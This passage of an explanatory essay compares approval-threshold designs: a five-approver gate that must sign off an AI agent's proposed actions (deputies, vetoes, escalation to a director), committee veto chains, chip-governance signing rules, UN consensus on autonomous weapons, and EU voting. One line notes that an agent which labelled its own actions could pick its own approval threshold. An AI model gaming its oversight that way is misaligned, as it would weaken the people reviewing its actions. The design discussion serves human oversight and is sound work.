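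Every rule in those samples requires approval from everyone on its list. The sample policy for EP-QUORUM also requires all three approvals, in a fixed order, and in Kumaresan's example two marketing managers must both approve a social media post. Short examples have short lists, but a company that copies one of these also adopts its unanimity rule.

With five approvers and a threshold of three, the designs treat silence much alike and refusal very differently:

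| Design | Three yes, two silent | Three yes, two no |
|---|---|---|
| EP-QUORUM, threshold mode (Schrock) | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, unless a refusal ends the whole request |
| SW4-001 (SW4RM) | Enough votes; another rule decides | Enough votes; another rule decides |
| AIGA update review (Aylward) | Goes ahead | Both goes ahead and escalates |
| *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* | Goes ahead | Depends on r and the vetoes |
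| counter-sign (Kumaresan) | Goes ahead | Blocked if a no arrives in time |
| AWS | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Snowflake | Goes ahead | Blocked if a no arrives in time |

### Substitutes and dead ends

A deputy should replace an approver without adding a vote. If a company using EP-QUORUM in threshold mode adds five deputies to its list of five approvers, N becomes ten. The head of security and her deputy can then both sign, and four signatures may represent only two of the original seats. An approver and her deputy are different people with different keys, so none of the ten checks catches this. The gate needs an extra rule that counts each seat only once.

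Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has several kinds of substitute approvers for access requests. A fallback approver handles the request if the system can't find the requester's manager, according to Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package*. This covers a manager whose name is missing from the records, but not one who is on holiday. A company can also turn on escalation, which forwards the request to alternates if the original approvers are slow to respond, as Microsoft's *Request process and email notifications in entitlement management* describes.

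A Microsoft preview feature also lets approvers name their own delegates. A delegate can't pass the job on, which prevents long chains in which nobody knows who is responsible. But an approver can choose any user, which for a quorum could include someone who already has a seat or the person who made the proposal. The delegation covers only later requests, so it doesn't help with one that is already waiting.

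If too many approvers become unavailable, the panel may be unable to remove them, because removal also requires approvals. AWS's *Troubleshooting* lists recovering such a team as one of its scenarios, and Snowflake lets customers ask its support staff to intervene. Such an override is useful, but it lets someone outside the panel bypass the threshold. The written rule should name that party and state what evidence they need.

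### A policy for the five approvers

None of these designs covers everything the company in the running example needs, but it can combine their better parts. The times below are only illustrative:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Seats | N = 5, including vacant seats. Each seat counts once and has its own key. Nobody may approve their own proposal. |
| Action | Approvals apply to the hash of one stored proposal. Any edit, or any change to the systems it covers, starts a new vote. |
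| Routine actions | Three approvals |
| Irreversible actions | Four approvals |
| Rejection | Three refusals, or a veto |
| Veto | The payments owner may veto an action that affects her service if she names the fault in writing. Her silence is not a veto. |
| Substitutes | Each seat has one named deputy from outside the panel, who takes over after 30 minutes of silence and can't delegate further. |
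| Waiting time | If payments are affected, the gate waits up to an hour for the payments owner or her deputy to respond. |
| Deadline | After two hours, or as soon as the threshold is out of reach, an undecided proposal goes to a director. |
| Director's powers | To fill one seat if both its holder and the deputy are silent, or to order one new vote on new evidence. If neither produces enough approvals within two more hours, the gate rejects the action. |
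| Changes to this policy | Four approvals and a week's delay. Pending proposals stay under the old rule. |

The gate uses a fixed list to classify each action as routine or irreversible, because an agent that labelled its own actions could choose its own approval threshold. For example, issuing new credentials while the old ones still work is routine, but cancelling the old ones is irreversible. The two thresholds come from the earlier cost calculation, with C = 100 for routine actions and C = 1,000 for irreversible ones.

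In each case, the approval and rejection thresholds add up to more than five, so the votes can never meet both. The waiting time gives the payments owner a chance to veto. Without it, three quick approvals could start the agent while the owner was still reading.

At 9:00 the agent proposes to cancel stolen credentials. The AI reviewer approves at 9:01, the head of security at 9:05 and the engineer at 9:20. The compliance officer is on a plane and the payments owner is ill, so at 9:30 both seats pass to their deputies. The payments deputy checks the plan and approves at 9:50. That is the fourth approval, and it also ends the wait for a veto, so the gate cancels the credentials without a response from the compliance deputy. A unanimity rule would still require the compliance deputy's approval, and a 900-second window would have closed at 9:16.

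If neither deputy had responded, the director could have filled one of the empty seats at 11:00 and supplied the fourth approval herself. She couldn't have supplied two. Deputies make this less likely. If they cover half of the missing approvals, a sound action gets four of five approvals 97.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% without deputies. (Both figures leave out vetoes and the director.)

Suppose instead that everyone is at work and the compliance officer refuses because a form is missing, while the other four approve. The gate allows the action and records the refusal. The company can supply the form later, but waiting for it would give the thief time to copy data that the company can't get back.

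Now suppose the payments owner is the one who refuses, writing that the plan leaves out her old billing component. Her refusal is a veto, so the gate stops the action despite four approvals and sends her reason to the agent. The agent adds the component, which changes the proposal's hash, so all five approvers vote again on the new version.

Software can check that the payments owner has filled in a reason, but not whether the reason is good. If she writes that she wants two more engineers, the gate will accept it as a veto unless a person intervenes. The policy therefore needs another clause that lets any other approver ask the director to rule on whether the reason describes a fault in the plan. If the director rules that it doesn't, the veto becomes an ordinary refusal and the four approvals are enough. This gives the director some power over the payments owner, but it prevents one person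 from holding out indefinitely.

The vote could split 3–2, with the head of security, the engineer and the AI reviewer approving and the compliance officer and the payments owner refusing. The payments owner is uneasy about the timing but can't name a fault. If the proposed action is only to issue new credentials alongside the old ones, three approvals are enough and the agent goes ahead.

If the agent wants to cancel the old credentials, it needs a fourth approval that it can no longer get, so the gate sends the case to the director at once. She can't fill a seat, because every approver has responded, and she can't overrule the two refusals. She can ask for new evidence, such as a list of every service that has used the old credentials in the past month. If the list shows that they have all switched to the new ones, the payments owner may well change her mind in the second vote and give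 the fourth approval. If both approvers who refused do so again, the gate rejects the cancellation and the thief's copy of the credentials keeps working. The agent can then propose an action that the company can undo, which needs only three approvals, such as blocking log-ins from outside the company's network.

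## Approval rules among companies, institutions and states

The five approvers in the running example form one panel with one threshold. In many companies, a proposal has to pass several panels, so even if each panel decides by majority, the overall rule can amount to unanimity among the panels.

### Several committees, one veto each

Suppose a company wants to let its agent replace credentials without asking each time, and the plan needs approval from a security committee, an ethics committee and a risk committee. Each committee has five members and decides by majority, so no individual has a veto, but each committee does because all three must approve. The plan can pass with nine approvals out of fifteen if three come from each committee, and it can fail with twelve if two committees approve unanimously and the third votes three to two against. Three members of the same committee can therefore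 block the plan, whereas it would take eight on a single panel of fifteen that decides by majority.

Stanford Law School calls this kind of arrangement a "veto chain". How many sound plans it blocks depends on whether committee members err independently. If they do, and each member approves a sound plan 90% of the time, each committee passes it 99.1% of the time, all three pass it 97.5% of the time, and seven would all pass it 94.2% of the time. But the members of a committee share a brief and hear each other's objections, so they probably tend to refuse together. If each committee votes as one person and approves 90% of sound plans, three committees pass 72.9% of them and seven pass 47.8%.

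The delay also grows with the number of committees. If each committee meets once a month, a plan waits half a month on average for each meeting, so approval takes a month and a half for three committees in turn and three and a half months for seven. Sending the plan to all of them at once cuts the average wait to about three weeks for three committees and less than a month for seven.

Stanford Law School accepts that a hospital or a bank may want this friction, as long as the choice is deliberate. The friction makes sense when the committees check different things, such as whether a plan is secure and whether it is fair to customers. If all three committees review the same risk, the company could require approval from any two of them, which would raise the share of sound plans that pass from 72.9% to 97.2%.

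### Chip rules that every major state must sign

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply the same choices to states. They propose building a security processor into AI chips. The processor could prove to outsiders what a chip has computed or enforce rules, for instance by blocking the training of models above a certain size until they pass safety checks.

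Whoever can change those rules has great power over AI development, so much depends on who must approve a change. The basic version of the proposal works like this:

- New rules need the signature of every approver. The approvers are major states or blocs, and the chip recognises their signatures from the day it is made.
- Each set of rules expires, for example after three months. A chip that has received no update by then locks.
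- A majority of the approvers can extend the current rules.

Expiry forces chip owners to install the latest rules. Without it, a state could delay an update on its own chips until everyone else had installed it, and would then be the only one able to do what the new rules forbid.

But expiry alone would let any state refuse to sign the next set of rules and wait for the world's AI chips to lock. If that state had secretly found a way around the lock, only its own chips would keep running. Majority extension prevents this because the other states can keep the current rules in force without the objector.

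Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a single approver extend the rules. The trouble is that all the states could agree on stricter rules, after which one of them could secretly extend the old ones and use them in some of its data centres. The chips there would have no way of knowing that newer rules existed. With three approvers, the options are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can secretly keep the old rules alive | Who can let the chips lock |
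|---|---|---|
| One | Any one state | Only all three together |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Only all three together | Any one state |

Requiring signatures from two of the three states is the best compromise, but two states can still threaten to withhold their signatures and let the chips lock unless the third gives in to their demands. With five approvers and a majority rule, three would have to join together to make the same threat.

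A state that signs both the new rules and an extension of the old ones acts like a Byzantine member that endorses both sides. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a security processor of the same kind, which would number its signatures and would not produce two that conflict. They leave the details to later research.

Majority extension keeps the chips running but doesn't help anyone change the rules. If the current rules turn out to be too lax, four states out of five can only keep renewing them while the fifth refuses to sign anything stricter. The fifth may have a hidden reason to refuse, such as exploiting a flaw in the chips that the update would fix. Partly because of this danger, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies what states do, without enforcing rules on the chips, would probably be more stable. If one side detects the other cheating,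 it can respond at once.

### Why major states would want a veto

The main alternative is to accept a new rule when at least k of n votes support it. Some states could have more votes than others, and even a large company might negotiate a vote.

A major state that can't block new rules alone has reason to worry about this. The others could slow down the type of chip it relies on, or use the threat of such a rule to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block. (They put that number at n − k, but it takes n − k + 1.)

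Existing institutions support this prediction. Amendments to the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5%, so it has a veto even though no rule explicitly gives it one. The UN Security Council's rules explicitly give a veto to each of its five permanent members. A substantive resolution there needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any permanent member.

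A state might still accept a supermajority rule if it doesn't know which state the others will outvote. The rule would then protect it from a rival that became too powerful. Smaller states could share one approver's seat as a bloc, although that adds a second layer of voting, as with the company's committees.

Losing a vote would also matter less if expired chips didn't lock completely. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would revert to a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. The baseline would always allow small-scale computation, and a state that disliked the new rules could let its chips fall back to it. But it would be hard to build into early versions of the technology, and a major state would probably not accept losing the ability to do frontier AI research indefinitely.

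Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This protects chip owners from abusive updates. But states would most likely want to start with lax rules and tighten them when new evidence of danger appears, and a ratchet prevents this.

### The most risk-tolerant state sets the level

Aarne and Petrie point out that if every new restriction needs unanimous consent, the most risk-tolerant approver decides how much risk everyone takes. Suppose five states consider a rule that limits the training of very large models. Each supports the rule only if it thinks the yearly risk of a disaster without it exceeds its threshold, and the five thresholds are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. If all five estimate the risk at 1.5%, three support the rule and it passes by majority. Under unanimity, it would pass only if their estimate were above 5%. Adding a sixth state could raise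 that figure but not lower it.

Requiring unanimity at an AI agent's approval gate makes action harder, because nothing happens there without approval. But when the proposal is to restrict an activity, the activity continues unless the proposal passes, so one state that isn't worried about the activity can block the restriction. Requiring unanimity for a restriction therefore has the same effect as setting an approval threshold of one for the activity, and it brings back the unilateralist's curse.

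The other four states could try to win the fifth's consent, for example by offering it a larger share of the benefits of AI. That may be worthwhile, but it also rewards a state for pretending to worry less than it does.

Aarne and Petrie consider reversing the default, so that the chips lock when the rules expire and no majority can extend them. AI development would then continue only while every approver keeps signing. In the example, the most cautious state would set the level at 0.1%. They suggest that one could see this as an advantage, because AI development could affect the survival of humanity and so perhaps should need the consent of every major stakeholder.

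They think the veto would be more workable if it covered only chips for AI research and development, while chips that run existing systems fell back to the baseline. A wrongful block would then delay new models without switching off the ones that hospitals and companies already use. That seems a sensible way to limit the damage, but a state could still hold out for money or technology in return for its signature.

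### The talks on autonomous weapons

Any one party can prevent an agreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects, and the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Informal meetings began in 2014, and the parties set up a group of government experts in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The expert group also adopts its reports by consensus, under a mandate published by the United Nations (2022).

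Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus differs slightly from unanimity because it requires only that no state formally objects. A state can join a consensus while recording its reservations, or even declaring that parts of the text don't bind it. An absent or silent delegation therefore doesn't block a decision, just as an absent approver doesn't halt a running agent.

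A single hold-out can still disrupt a meeting. At the CCW meeting in November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if observers' participation was restricted, so the parties had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). On the first day of the review conference in November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state backed the demand.

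By September 2026, 70 of the parties had declared support for negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Whether that was enough depends on the threshold:

| Rule | What it requires of 128 parties | Enough with 70 declared supporters? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 65 in favour | Yes |
| Two thirds | 86 in favour | Not without 16 more |
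| Consensus | No objection | No |

Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, proposed the two-thirds rule as a fallback for when delegates can't reach consensus, which would remain the aim. She argues that the consensus rule is more a tradition than a legal requirement. Delegates adopted the treaty without a vote in 1980 because they couldn't agree on how to vote, and later conferences treated this as a precedent. In 1995, UN lawyers advised that the precedent was not binding and that the conference could choose another procedure.

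The parties kept consensus, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it weakened the mandate over the last days of the November conference. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording is specific:

| When | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
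| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus", an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus", an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" even after the text no longer promised a treaty. The United States had proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

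After 13 years of discussion, the states had agreed to start developing international rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief and the president of the conference both called this a "significant achievement". The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which asked only for "elements of an instrument", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the experts must work by consensus, so any state that dislikes the draft can block it again.

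### The voting rule and the real disagreement

The consensus rule may not be the only cause of all this. The best evidence for blaming it is a vote on the same subject three weeks earlier. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Only five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Votes are common in that committee, which held them on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted in its 2025 session, Ebo and Prizeman report.

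The comparison is imperfect because the General Assembly has more members than the weapons convention, and its resolutions are generally only recommendations, so a yes vote commits a state to little. Some of the 163 states that voted yes might have hesitated over a binding treaty.

Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement on killer robots. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, instead counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The two reports are hard to reconcile, though a government could call for negotiations and still hope for a mild result. The objectors have also changed over time. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) named India and Russia as the countries that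 had recently blocked proposals to negotiate.

Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, gives other reasons for the impasse. States haven't fully agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, they distrust one another, and they have reduced the debate to a choice between a binding treaty and nothing. Changing the threshold would not solve any of these problems.

A majority rule would probably have started treaty negotiations in 2026, but it could not have made Russia or the United States accept the result, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions faced the same obstacle and negotiated their own treaties outside the convention in 1997 and 2008. According to Rosert, these treaties had 164 and 110 parties by January 2021, while the convention's original protocol on mines had 95. The United States,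 Russia and China joined neither ban.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recommends the same course for autonomous weapons, with majority votes on both procedure and substance. Rosert would rather change the rule and keep every state in the negotiations, because states that oppose a ban may gradually change their position if they keep hearing the arguments for it. She also grants that states are more likely to comply with rules they have all accepted. That is a good reason to seek consensus, but a weaker reason to require it before negotiations can begin, because a state that dislikes the final treaty can still decline to join.

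The consensus rule therefore explains much of the delay and the weak wording. But a stronger treaty might still fail to restrain the countries that build most of these weapons, because of the disagreement among states.

### How the EU and other organisations decide

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, takes most decisions by qualified majority but needs unanimity on tax and most foreign and defence policy. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, a qualified majority normally means at least 55% of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so the three largest can't block a decision by themselves, although they have well over 35% of the population.

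Abstentions have opposite effects under the two rules. With a qualified majority, an abstaining state doesn't count toward the 15 needed, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. With unanimity, abstentions don't prevent adoption under Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A government with doubts can therefore let a decision pass without supporting it, which makes the Council's unanimity closer to the UN's consensus than to a threshold of k = N.

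The Council adopted the EU's AI Act under the qualified-majority procedure, so no single government could have vetoed it. The Act excludes military systems, and a common EU policy on autonomous weapons would generally need unanimity. The Act created an AI Board, with one representative from each member state, to advise on how to apply it. Under Article 65, two-thirds of these representatives, or 18 of 27, must approve the Board's rules of procedure.

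Majority voting is the most common rule among international organisations. The political scientists Blake and Payton classified the founding rules of about 300 organisations set up between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Unanimity is more common in small organisations and security organisations. This fits the argument by the legal scholars Posner and Sykes that unanimity makes joining more attractive because it assures each state that the others can't exploit it.

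These figures describe written rules, which states don't always use. The World Bank seldom holds formal votes, and the World Trade Organization turns to a majority vote only when it can't reach consensus. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may vote at their review conferences, but they have never adopted a decision that way. The states without nuclear weapons could outvote the states that have them, but would have no way to carry out a decision those states rejected.
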